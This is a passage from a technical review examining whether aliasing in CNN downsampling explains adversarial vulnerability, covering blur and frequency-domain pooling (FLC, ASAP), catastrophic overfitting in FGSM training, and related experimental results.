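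They applied the measure to a 28-layer wide ResNet and a version of the 18-layer ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. In the wide ResNet, the correlation between aliasing and robust accuracy was −0.87 and −0.97 at the first pair of downsampling operations (the main path and the shortcut), and −0.77 and −0.91 at the second pair. In the 18-layer network, the difference was clear at the first two downsampling steps, but not at the last.

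These correlations combine ordinary networks, which had a robust accuracy of zero, with adversarially trained ones, which had far higher robust accuracy. Any property on which the two groups differ will correlate strongly with robustness, even if it makes no difference within either group. The ordinary wide ResNet from RobustBench had less aliasing than the one Grabinski and colleagues trained themselves but was no more robust, which fits badly with a simple causal explanation.

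A second experiment allows comparisons within the robust group. Grabinski and colleagues trained the 18-layer network in several ways, attacked each version with PGD and measured aliasing at its first downsampling step.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.29% | 0.00% | 12.12 |
| FGSM, full length | 90.85% | 7.05% | 9.31 |
| PGD | 85.06% | 56.37% | 6.30 |
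| FGSM, stopped early using PGD | 80.16% | 39.76% | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped early using aliasing | 82.91% | 52.43% | 5.78 |
| "Free" adversarial training, a faster variant | 83.86% | 48.10% | 5.62 |
| Scheme by Rice and colleagues | 84.58% | 46.70% | 3.99 |

Aliasing separates robust networks from fragile ones much better than it ranks the robust ones. The correlation between aliasing and accuracy under PGD is −0.90 across all seven rows, but +0.19 among the five networks that resisted PGD reasonably well. Five networks are too few to rule out a relation, but the most robust of them had the most aliasing, and the one with the least aliasing ranked fourth in robustness.

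### Aliasing when FGSM training collapses

The second row of the table shows catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM examples still resists FGSM but loses almost all its resistance to PGD. Grabinski and colleagues, who call it robust overfitting, found that this happened to the wide ResNet after 60 to 70 passes through the training data and to the 18-layer network after about 180. In each network, aliasing rose sharply at that point and stayed high. Both networks also became much more confident, including in the wrong answers that PGD produced.

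The rise in aliasing coincides closely enough with the collapse to help detect it. Developers usually guard against the collapse by running a PGD attack after each training pass and stopping when accuracy drops. Grabinski and colleagues instead stopped when aliasing rose more than a third above its running median. With thresholds between 30% and 35%, this rule chose the same stopping point as PGD in all five test runs, and the check took about a third less time. They chose the threshold from networks they had already trained and can't guarantee that it works for other designs or datasets. In their table, the network stopped by aliasing is more robust than the one stopped by PGD (52% against 40%), but if both rules choose the same stopping point, that gap probably comes from differences between training runs.

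Neither the collapse nor the comparison between networks shows whether aliasing makes networks vulnerable to attack. Attacks may exploit aliasing, as Grabinski and colleagues believe, in which case a network becomes robust partly by learning to downsample properly. But the reduced aliasing could just as well be a by-product of adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore faint, fine patterns because an attacker can add them to any picture. Filters that ignore fine patterns pass fewer high frequencies to the next stride, which leaves less to alias. Smoother filters would then produce both the robustness and the low aliasing, and the two would correlate even if no attack relied on a stride. This explanation also fits the collapse, if the filters suddenly start responding to fine detail again.

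The spectra of the attacks are equally hard to interpret. When Grabinski and colleagues ran AutoAttack, its changes to the images were mostly low-frequency against robust networks. Against networks without that protection, they could be in any part of the spectrum, and after a collapse they were mostly high-frequency. High-frequency attacks would be expected if the attacks worked through aliasing, but they have other possible explanations. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, attribute the tendency to convolution with small filters that treat every position alike, which a network would have with or without a stride.

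Grabinski et al. don't claim that aliasing is the only cause of CNNs' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. In their later paper on FLC pooling, a layer that removes the frequencies that would alias, they write that there are many causes, and first list the large number of dimensions in the feature space and the sparse training data.

### Removing aliasing without adversarial training

An experiment that changes the aliasing but not the training can provide stronger evidence of cause than a correlation can. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba built a defence that does this through fixed changes to the network's layers. It has no trained parameters and uses no attacked images in training.

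The first change is a blur before every stride. Zhang chose among standard kernels, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba derived the blur's strength from the sampling theorem, so it should remove everything above the new Nyquist frequency. In practice, their filters were only three to seven values wide, so some aliasing remains.

Max pooling gets two blurs, one before and one after taking the maximum. The paper justifies the first blur heuristically, by treating max pooling as irregular sampling that picks one value from each neighbourhood.

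For ReLU, they apply the activation on a finer grid, as Karras and colleagues did. They calculate that a modest enlargement is nearly enough to prevent aliasing, because a polynomial of degree four matches ReLU with an error of less than 1% on normally distributed inputs. Doubling the resolution and blurring away the upper half of the frequencies makes room for the new frequencies that such a polynomial can create.

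An attacker can defeat this reasoning, though, by producing a feature map that is strong in high frequencies and weak in low ones. An aliasing error that is small compared with the whole map may then be large compared with its low-frequency part. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore also limit how much of a map ReLU may delete. Their quantile-adjusted ReLU is

QReLU_q(Z) = max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0)

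where Z_q is the value below which a share q of the channel's values lie. With q = 0.4, at least 60% of the values survive. Take a channel with the values −5, −3, −2, −1, 1 and 4. The ordinary ReLU gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4. The 40% quantile is −2, so the adjusted version first adds 2 to every value and gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6. If the quantile is already positive, nothing changes.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested VGG-11 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives some results for L-infinity PGD with 20 steps. "Input blur" means a single [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] blur applied to the photograph.

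| Network and data | Defence | No attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | None | 86.48% | 30.58% | 3.36% | 0.03% |
| | Input blur | 81.61% | 39.86% | 10.54% | 0.35% |
| | Anti-aliasing | 83.13% | 54.75% | 22.27% | 1.84% |
| | Adversarial training | 75.35% | 64.67% | 52.90% | 29.90% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | None | 66.61% | 4.04% | 0.36% | 0.01% |
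| | Input blur | 64.33% | 4.19% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| | Anti-aliasing | 48.53% | 21.83% | 4.55% | 0.34% |
| | Adversarial training | 55.57% | 45.41% | 35.71% | 18.75% |

The short filters raised VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the weakest attack by 24 points, a large gain for a network that has never trained on adversarial examples, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by only about 3 points. But at strength 8 almost no accuracy remained, while adversarial training preserved nearly 30%. ResNet-50 also lost 18 points of clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, more than it lost with adversarial training. If attacks depended mainly on aliasing, removing most of it should have made more difference at strength 8. The short filters leave some aliasing in place, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the vulnerability aliasing accounts for.

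It is also unclear whether the gain at low strength comes from reduced aliasing. Every blur makes a network less responsive to fine detail, whether or not that detail would have aliased. The input blur alone produced more than a third of the gain on CIFAR-10 at strength 2, although it doesn't remove high frequencies that arise inside the network. On TinyImageNet it barely helped, which supports Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's view that naive blurring isn't enough. A cleaner control would put the same blurs after the strides instead of before them, so that the network loses detail but still aliases.

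In VGG-11, blurring alone gave about the same robustness as blurring with the quantile adjustment, but in ResNet-50 it gave much less. With the adjustment, ReLU sets fewer values to zero and so is closer to a linear function, which could affect robustness for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

Two other results are consistent with Grabinski and colleagues' finding that the early reductions matter most. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba divided each network into five blocks and treated only the first few. Treating two or three was usually enough for nearly the full benefit, but not for ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD. Ribeiro and Schön found the largest share of aliased frequencies in the last layers, so aliasing doesn't appear to do the most harm where it is most common.

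### Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training

Treating the whole network usually added only 10% to 30% to the training time, compared with 200% to 300% for adversarial training, so the two are easy to combine. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba treated the first two blocks and trained on a mixture of clean images and L-infinity PGD examples. The table compares the results under a PGD attack of strength 8.

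| Network and data | L-infinity, adversarial training | L-infinity, with anti-aliasing | L2, adversarial training | L2, with anti-aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 29.90% | 28.90% | 33.74% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 42.08% | 39.50% | 22.28% | 38.29% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 9.51% | 7.92% | 20.61% | 33.62% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 18.75% | 15.48% | 26.29% | 47.10% |

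Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points under the L-infinity attack and raised it by 3 to 21 points under the L2 attack. Clean accuracy changed little and sometimes rose. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba suggest that anti-aliasing helps a model trained against one type of attack resist another type. They attribute the small L-infinity losses to the narrower choice of models and perhaps to adversarial training overfitting to that attack.

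The paper doesn't give the units of the strengths 2, 4 and 8. For L-infinity, they are presumably steps on the scale from 0 to 255, since the toy example uses 16/255. The L2 strengths can't be on that scale, because an L2 change of 2/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each by about 0.04 of a step, far too little to cut VGG-11's accuracy from 86% to 36%. A scale from 0 to 1 also seems unlikely. An L2 strength of 2 would then be four times the limit researchers usually apply to CIFAR-10, and it would be surprising if a network trained against L-infinity attacks still classified 66% of images correctly at that strength. The L2 figures can be compared with each other, but not safely with those in other work.

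### Robust networks and hidden gradients

Some of the L2 results are suspiciously good. For the ResNet-50 with both defences on TinyImageNet, accuracy under the L2 version of FGSM fell only from 57.0% to 54.4% as the attack strength rose from 0 to 8. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that both L2 attacks "appear completely beaten" in this case. Weak attacks can't fully explain this, because at strength 8 the same L2 attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 15% under FGSM and less than 1% under PGD.

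A flat curve can mean that the network is robust or that the attack has stopped working. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so a defence that spoils the gradient defeats them without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a network first rounded every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel would usually have no effect, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to follow. The network would seem robust, but someone who tried many larger changes within the limit might soon find one that fooled it.

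Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reply that their changes are fully differentiable and work the same way in training and testing. They argue that the network would not have trained properly if the gradients were useless, and that PGD has access to the same gradients that training used. This does rule out rounding, random noise and other steps that break the gradient outright. PGD also did more damage than FGSM in all their experiments, as one would expect if the gradients are informative.

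The reply doesn't settle the question, because training needs gradients with respect to the weights that are useful on average over many images, while an attack needs gradients with respect to the pixels that are useful near one particular image. A differentiable network can be so confident about an image that its loss is almost flat there, or its loss can curve so sharply that the gradient points the wrong way after a short distance. Catastrophic overfitting is an example. The network that Grabinski and colleagues trained on FGSM for the full length was differentiable and reached 91% clean accuracy, but it resisted only FGSM and not PGD. A better attack might also find failures that twenty steps of PGD miss.

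AutoAttack would be a stronger test because its gradient attacks adjust their own step sizes, and one of them uses a loss that doesn't flatten when the network is very confident. It also includes a gradient-free attack, which tries changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. If that attack fooled the ResNet-50 on many images that PGD had left correct, hidden gradients would largely explain the flat L2 curves. If it found few new failures, the gain from combining anti-aliasing with adversarial training would be much more credible. A simpler check, using only the original code, is to raise the L2 limit until the attacker could replace the whole picture. Accuracy under PGD must then fall to zero if the attack still works.

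## Pooling in the frequency domain

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's short blurs left some aliasing at every stride, and their tests did not include AutoAttack. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) instead use a layer, FLC pooling, that deletes the frequencies a smaller grid cannot represent. They tested it with AutoAttack after FGSM training.

### Cutting the spectrum

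FLC pooling halves the width and height of a feature map in four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each channel.
2. Rearrange the result so that the lowest frequencies are at the centre and the highest at the edges.
3. Keep the central half in each direction and discard the rest.
4. Undo the rearrangement and transform the smaller array back into a feature map.

A 32-by-32 map becomes a 32-by-32 spectrum. The crop keeps a 16-by-16 block of it, and the inverse transform of that block is a 16-by-16 map. The layer has no weights to learn and no settings to choose. (The printed formulas divide by the number of values in both transforms, which would make the output far too small. One division, by the size of the original map, is correct.)

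The table applies the layer to the two cosines that stride 2 cannot tell apart.

| Wave across eight pixels | Stride 2 alone | [1, 2, 1] blur, then stride 2 | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.85, 0, −0.85, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Three cycles | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.15, 0, −0.15, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The same cut had appeared a year earlier under the name F-pooling. Zhendong Zhang (2021), in *Frequency Pooling*, who is not the Zhang of blur pooling, designed it to make networks steadier under shifts. His definition of equivariance avoids the problem of moving a half-size map by half a grid step. A downsampler D counts as equivariant if there is some way of enlarging its output, U, such that

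shift(U(D(x))) = U(D(shift(x)))

For F-pooling, U pads the small spectrum with zeros to the original size and transforms it back. Applying D and then U removes the high frequencies of x and leaves the low ones unchanged. A circular shift changes only the phase of each wave, so shifting before or after these two steps gives the same result.

F-pooling also gives the best possible reconstruction in the least-squares sense. If x_low and x_high are the parts of x below and above the new limit, the squared error of the enlarged map is

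‖U(D(x)) − x_low‖² + ‖x_high‖²

F-pooling makes the first term zero, and no choice of D can reduce the second, because U never produces high frequencies. Zhendong Zhang restricts this theorem to "anti-aliasing" downsamplers, which he defines as those whose m output values contain no frequency above m/2. Any row of m values meets that condition, including the output of a plain stride. The theorem still holds, since its proof works for any downsampler, but the definition doesn't match the usual meaning of freedom from aliasing, which is that no output value depends on a frequency the new grid cannot represent.

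The Fourier transform of a real row stores each wave as a pair of entries, one at a positive frequency and one at the matching negative frequency. When the smaller grid has an even number of positions, the crop keeps only one entry of the pair at the new frequency limit. The output then contains imaginary numbers, and a network that discards them is no longer exactly equivariant. Setting the unpaired entry to zero solves this but loses information, which matters most on small maps. Zhendong Zhang judged the error acceptable and left the entry in. The crop printed for FLC pooling also keeps it.

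Wavelet pooling, as Zhendong Zhang describes Williams and Li's version, instead splits a map into frequency bands with a wavelet transform, keeps the lowest band, and repeats this until the map is small enough. With the simplest wavelet, the lowest band of a row is the sum of each pair of neighbours, up to a constant. This is equivalent to the [1, 1] blur followed by stride 2, which lets 38% of the three-cycle wave through. The aliasing remains because wavelet pooling discards the other bands, which contain what is needed to cancel it in a complete wavelet transform.

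### Steadiness under shifts

A single F-pooling layer is exactly equivariant, apart from the unpaired frequency, but a network with several of them is not. Zhendong Zhang attributes this to the enlargement step, which suits a single layer but not a stack. The activations between the layers seem to be the real obstacle, since any number of F-pooling layers would remain equivariant if only convolutions separated them. Similarly, in Michaeli and colleagues' ConvNeXt, ideal filters alone did not stop half-pixel shifts from changing some predictions.

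The handling of image borders matters at least as much. Zhendong Zhang compared F-pooling with blur pooling in a ResNet-50 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With zero padding, which most networks use, consistency was 82.63% for F-pooling, 82.26% for blur pooling and 80.17% for the ordinary network. With convolutions that wrap around the edges, it was 91.01%, 87.77% and 87.97%, respectively. F-pooling's exact frequency cutoff therefore had a clear advantage over blur pooling only when the rest of the network also preserved circular shifts.

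He also removed more frequencies than the theory requires. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, keeping a quarter of the frequencies in each direction instead of half lowered accuracy from 73.93% to 62.62%, while consistency stayed at about 57.5%. The extra frequencies he removed evidently contained detail useful for classification.

Grabinski and colleagues report a larger advantage for the cut on CIFAR-10, using networks that had never trained on attacked images.

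| Downsampling | Clean accuracy | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 86.48% |
| Blur pooling | 95.04% | 86.19% |
| Content-dependent blur | 94.97% | 91.47% |
| FLC pooling | 94.66% | 94.46% |

The blur pooling result is hard to reconcile with other work. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that blur pooling suits larger images, but in Chaman and Dokmanić's tests a 5×5 blur clearly raised consistency on CIFAR-10. The kernel, the training recipe or the kind of shift may explain the difference. FLC pooling probably does outperform the ordinary network, since the gap is large, but its lead over a well-tuned blur is less certain.

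### Ordinary training and FGSM training

Grabinski and colleagues tested whether FLC pooling makes a network resist attacks without adversarial training, as it should if aliasing were the main reason that attacks succeed. They used CIFAR-10 and a PreAct-ResNet-18, a version of the 18-layer ResNet that normalises and activates its maps before each convolution. FLC pooling raised accuracy from 7.15% to 10.00% under PGD with a limit of only 1/255, and from 6.68% to 11.27% under an L2 limit of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. They conclude that removing aliasing is not enough and that the network also needs adversarial training.

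The results are very different with FGSM training. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after this training, with attacks limited to 8/255. The last column is for a wider 28-layer network.

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% | 28.54% |
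| Blur pooling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Content-dependent blur | 90.35% | 77.39% | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% | 0.00% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% | 38.37% |

Every network that completed training without FLC pooling lost all or nearly all of its resistance to AutoAttack. The network with FLC pooling still classified more than a third of the images correctly. Its accuracy was less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain its robustness, unlike in some of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's results.

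However, the 3.76% figure for early stopping looks too low. In the same group's earlier study, an 18-layer network trained with early stopping kept about 40% accuracy under PGD, compared with 11.82% here. On the wide network, where early stopping worked properly, FLC pooling's advantage was about 10 points instead of 33.

No network collapsed on CIFAR-100, so the results there test FLC pooling's other benefits. AutoAttack accuracy was 11.13% for the ordinary network, 12.43% with blur pooling, 13.76% with wavelet pooling and 15.40% with FLC pooling. Clean accuracy also rose by nearly three points. These gains are modest, so most of the large difference on CIFAR-10 comes from avoiding the collapse.

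On a third dataset, CINIC-10, FLC pooling scored 36.28% under PGD and 49.61% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger test. Grabinski and colleagues suppose that AutoAttack's designers tuned it for other datasets. The lower figure is safer to use, and it still exceeds the 27.55% for early stopping.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with FLC pooling and FGSM reached 27.29% accuracy under attack at a limit of 4/255, against 26.24% for an earlier FGSM-trained network by Wong and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 63.52% against 55.62%. Two published networks trained by slower methods reached 29.22% and 34.96% under attack. The attack is labelled PGD in the table's column heading but AutoAttack in its caption. The comparison also has no strided network trained with the same recipe, so the one-point lead over Wong and colleagues' network is weak evidence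 about the effect of the pooling.

The runtime comparison also needs a correction. Its AutoAttack column lists 38.41% for FLC pooling and 11.82% for early stopping, but these are the PGD figures from the main table. The AutoAttack figures are 36.69% and 3.76%. The entries for other methods may also come from PGD, so the column is best read as a rough ranking. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 27.3 seconds with plain FGSM training, 34.5 with FLC pooling, 115.4 with PGD training and 219.4 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. FLC pooling thus added about a quarter to the time of FGSM training and was 3.3 times as fast as PGD training. On ImageNet the researchers measured no difference in runtime between FLC pooling and ordinary strides.

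### How FGSM training collapses

Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced the name "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that certain step sizes, learning-rate schedules and training lengths made the collapse more likely, and they used early stopping as a remedy.

The collapse can happen because FGSM takes only one step. Suppose that the loss rises steeply, peaks halfway to the perturbation limit ε, and falls back to its starting level at ε. FGSM steps past the peak and produces a harmless image, whereas PGD takes smaller steps and can find the peak. A network with this loss surface is therefore training on FGSM images that are hardly adversarial, so the training doesn't correct the collapse.

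Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in which accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. Moving from that average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so that attack did not detect the collapse.

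To study why the loss surface becomes so curved, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse deliberately in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They added a faint, class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and trained with attack limits of 4/255 and 6/255, at which the original images cause no collapse. The network collapsed when a pattern's strength was close to the attack limit. Much weaker patterns had no effect, and much stronger ones produced a robust classifier that used only the patterns.

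They propose that a pattern of this strength is easy to learn but not quite sufficient under attack, so the network must combine it with harder features of the photograph. This makes the network more nonlinear, until the curvature makes FGSM ineffective. The network can then drop the harder features and rely on the easy ones. A control experiment supports this. When the researchers removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, the network didn't need to combine features, curvature stayed low, and the collapse didn't occur.

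*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training attacks begin to lower the loss instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger added to its training images. Both descriptions are compatible with a curved loss surface, and neither requires aliasing.

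Aliasing could still contribute to the process. A sensitive filter and a stride might turn FGSM's fine pattern into a strong coarse signal, as in the toy edge filter. A slight change in the pattern would then have a large effect on later layers, which is one way to produce a sharply curved loss. Grabinski and colleagues had found that their aliasing measure rose sharply when networks collapsed, and they expected a network without aliased strides to train more reliably.

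### Removing aliasing or removing fine detail

FLC pooling prevents aliasing by removing high frequencies, so its success on CIFAR-10 could come from either effect. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept the strides unchanged and removed the high frequencies from the images instead. The table shows accuracy under a strong PGD attack.

| Training | Original images | Low-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
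| FGSM, limit 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, limit 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, limit 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, filtering the images once was enough to stop the collapse, and FGSM training then came within three points of PGD training. This favours fine detail as the cause, but the test doesn't completely separate the two explanations, because smoothing the images also reduces aliasing at the first strides.

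The filter failed when the attack limit was doubled to 16/255, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that FLC pooling also failed at that limit. Most of the patterns they added were coarse and still triggered the collapse, so high frequencies seem to be only one of several sources of easy, fragile features. The network can presumably use others when the attack limit is larger.

An experiment in the appendix of *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* bears more directly on aliasing. To test whether the cut discarded too much, Grabinski and colleagues added a second path that downsampled the original map with a plain stride, which reintroduced aliasing. PGD accuracy fell only from 38.41% to 38.30%. When the second path carried only the high frequencies, also subsampled with a stride, accuracy was 38.02%. If aliasing caused the collapse, reintroducing it should have made the collapse recur.

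The network might have learned to ignore the second path, particularly where the researchers placed the two maps side by side instead of adding them. But if the maps were added, the result contained a great deal of aliasing. The coarse wave would arrive through both paths and the false wave through only one, so the false wave would be half as strong as the coarse one. A [1, 2, 1] blur leaves a false three-cycle wave less than a fifth as strong as the true one, yet the networks with blur pooling collapsed. The amount of aliasing therefore doesn't predict which networks collapse. The benefit may come from a clean low-frequency copy of each map, whatever else the network receives with it.

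In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with only one convolutional layer of four filters, and it showed the same collapse around the sixth pass through the data. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, which subtracts a pixel's surroundings from the pixel and so responds strongly to fine noise. This collapse clearly involved sensitivity to fine detail, but not a long chain of aliased strides.

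### Repeat runs and cheaper cures

The size of FLC pooling's benefit also varies with the random seed. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) repeated the FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with three seeds per network. They also tested ASAP, a refinement of FLC pooling that smooths the frequency cutoff. These are the accuracies under PGD at 8/255, with standard deviations.

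| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14 ± 14.88% | 32.23 ± 0.68% | 32.65 ± 0.59% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52 ± 0.35% | 33.15 ± 0.19% | 33.20 ± 0.14% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36 ± 16.35% | 29.69 ± 11.81% | 37.62 ± 0.24% |

The ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18, which had fallen to 0.16% in the first paper, did not collapse in any run in the second. FLC pooling's advantage over it shrank from 38 points to less than one. The ordinary ResNet-18's average and spread match what two runs at about 30% and a third near zero would produce. FLC pooling on the widest network has a similar spread, so at least one of its runs probably went badly wrong too. Together, the two papers suggest that FLC pooling makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

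ASAP was steady in all nine runs, which is encouraging, but nine runs are too few to establish reliability. The 2023 paper also didn't test these networks with AutoAttack. That matters because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues produced collapsed networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet that withstood PGD, and only AutoAttack revealed the collapse.

Many other fixes leave the architecture unchanged. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including random noise added before the attack step, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on abnormal adversarial examples. Pan compares about twenty such methods on a ResNet-18 under a common recipe, using mostly published benchmark results. The table lists some of the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

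| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, best checkpoint | 37.28% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% |
| N-FGSM (stronger noise, no clipping) | 47.77% |
| GradAlign (penalty on curved loss) | 47.99% |
| LIET | 49.99% |
| Pan's method (resets weights to their average) | 50.45% |
| PGD | 44.33% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% |

FLC pooling's 36.69% belongs near the top row. The gap to the better methods is only approximate, because the benchmark uses label smoothing and a third as many passes through the data. But a plain FGSM network that keeps its best checkpoint does about as well as one with FLC pooling, and adding more noise does much better without extra computation. FLC pooling therefore looks uncompetitive as a fix for the collapse. Combining it with N-FGSM would show whether it adds anything, but neither pooling paper includes that experiment.

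The strongest models on RobustBench are even harder for FLC pooling to match. In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues noted that all the leading models there used additional training images, such as a set of one million generated images that made training take about twenty times as long. FLC pooling was meant to provide a fair amount of robustness with little computation, not to match those models.

### Ringing and the ASAP window

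Cutting off the spectrum sharply causes ringing, which appears as false light and dark bands parallel to edges. Multiplying a spectrum by a box that is 1 inside the limit and 0 outside it is the same as filtering the map with a sinc function, which has a central peak and ripples that fade slowly on both sides. These ripples produce the bands. Grabinski and colleagues show them around a zebra's head after a few rounds of FLC pooling. They class ringing as spectral leakage, a general term for the false frequencies or ripples that appear when a signal or its spectrum ends abruptly.

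ASAP (aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling) weakens the frequencies near the edge of the spectrum before making the cut. It multiplies the rearranged spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges:

H(n) = α − (1 − α) cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46

The table applies each method to a simple edge. The row wraps round at the ends.

| Method | Output for the row 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
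|---|---|
| Stride 2 alone | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| [1, 2, 1] blur, then stride 2 | 0.75, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| FLC pooling | 0.75, 1.10, 0.25, −0.10 |
| ASAP | 0.72, 1.02, 0.28, −0.02 |

FLC pooling overshoots by a tenth on both sides of the edge, and ASAP overshoots by about a fiftieth. The blur doesn't overshoot, because its weights are positive and add up to 1.

ASAP is closer to blur pooling than its description suggests. Its window multiplies a wave of frequency ω, in radians per pixel, by 25/46 + (21/46) cos ω. A blur with weights 21/92, 50/92 and 21/92 has exactly the same frequency response. These weights are close to those of the normalized [1, 2, 1] kernel, which are 23/92, 46/92 and 23/92. If the window spans the whole spectrum, as the paper describes, ASAP is equivalent to a light three-value blur followed by FLC pooling. The window equals 0.54 at the frequency where FLC pooling cuts off the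 spectrum, so it roughly halves the sudden drop there and leaves a weaker ripple.

Grabinski and colleagues also noticed that repeated Fourier transforms moved an image slightly to the right, which they attribute to numerical error. They corrected this by swapping rows and columns before every other transform. Their measurement of how well each method preserves the spectrum is less useful, because the average differences, 185 for ASAP and 240 for FLC pooling, are small compared with the standard deviations of around 30,000.

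Tests on ImageNet with ordinary training showed large gains over standard networks but tiny gains over FLC pooling. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with attacks limited to 1/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Downsampling | Clean | Corrupted images | FGSM | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.85% | 40.80% | 36.00% | 0.07% |
| FLC pooling | 77.13% | 50.51% | 59.05% | 0.53% |
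| ASAP | 77.12% | 50.76% | 57.72% | 0.67% |

In this table, FLC pooling accounts for nearly the whole gain in robustness to corruptions, although the abstract describes such robustness as something FLC pooling lacked. Part of the gain may come from differences in training, because the ordinary networks used ready-made weights from PyTorch, while the researchers trained the others themselves, one network of each kind. In MobileNet-v2, both methods lowered clean accuracy by about 4.5 points and barely improved robustness to corruptions.

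On CIFAR-10, where all networks used the same training recipe and five seeds, ASAP raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 76.93% to 78.68%, and FLC pooling raised it to 78.59%. Under APGD attack, ASAP raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered PreAct-ResNet-18's by 0.8. On ImageNet, an APGD attack that could change each colour value by a single step still succeeded on more than 98% of images in every network, so neither method gives useful protection without adversarial training.

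### Cleaner explanation maps for chest X-rays

Artefacts matter more directly when people look at what a network produces. In 2025 Arya and colleagues used ASAP and blur pooling in their chest X-ray networks, and both methods removed the grid pattern from the explanation maps.

On a pneumonia dataset with ResNet-50, the average overlap between the maps' brightest regions and boxes marking the disease rose from 4.7% to 9.6% with ASAP and 10.6% with blur pooling. The share of pneumonia cases detected rose from 74.8% to 77.5% with ASAP and 79.2% with blur pooling, while overall accuracy fell by about a point or less with ASAP and slightly more with blur pooling. However, the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 21.1% with ASAP and 20.1% with blur pooling.

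Classification performance fell more on a second dataset, which covers 14 kinds of chest abnormality. The overlap more than doubled, from 2.3% to over 5%, but mean average precision, a standard score for tasks with several labels, fell from 53.5% to just under 48% with either method. Arya and colleagues thought the ASAP maps looked slightly better, but the measured differences between ASAP and blur pooling were small and inconsistent, as expected if ASAP contains almost the same blur.

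## When shift invariance lowers adversarial robustness

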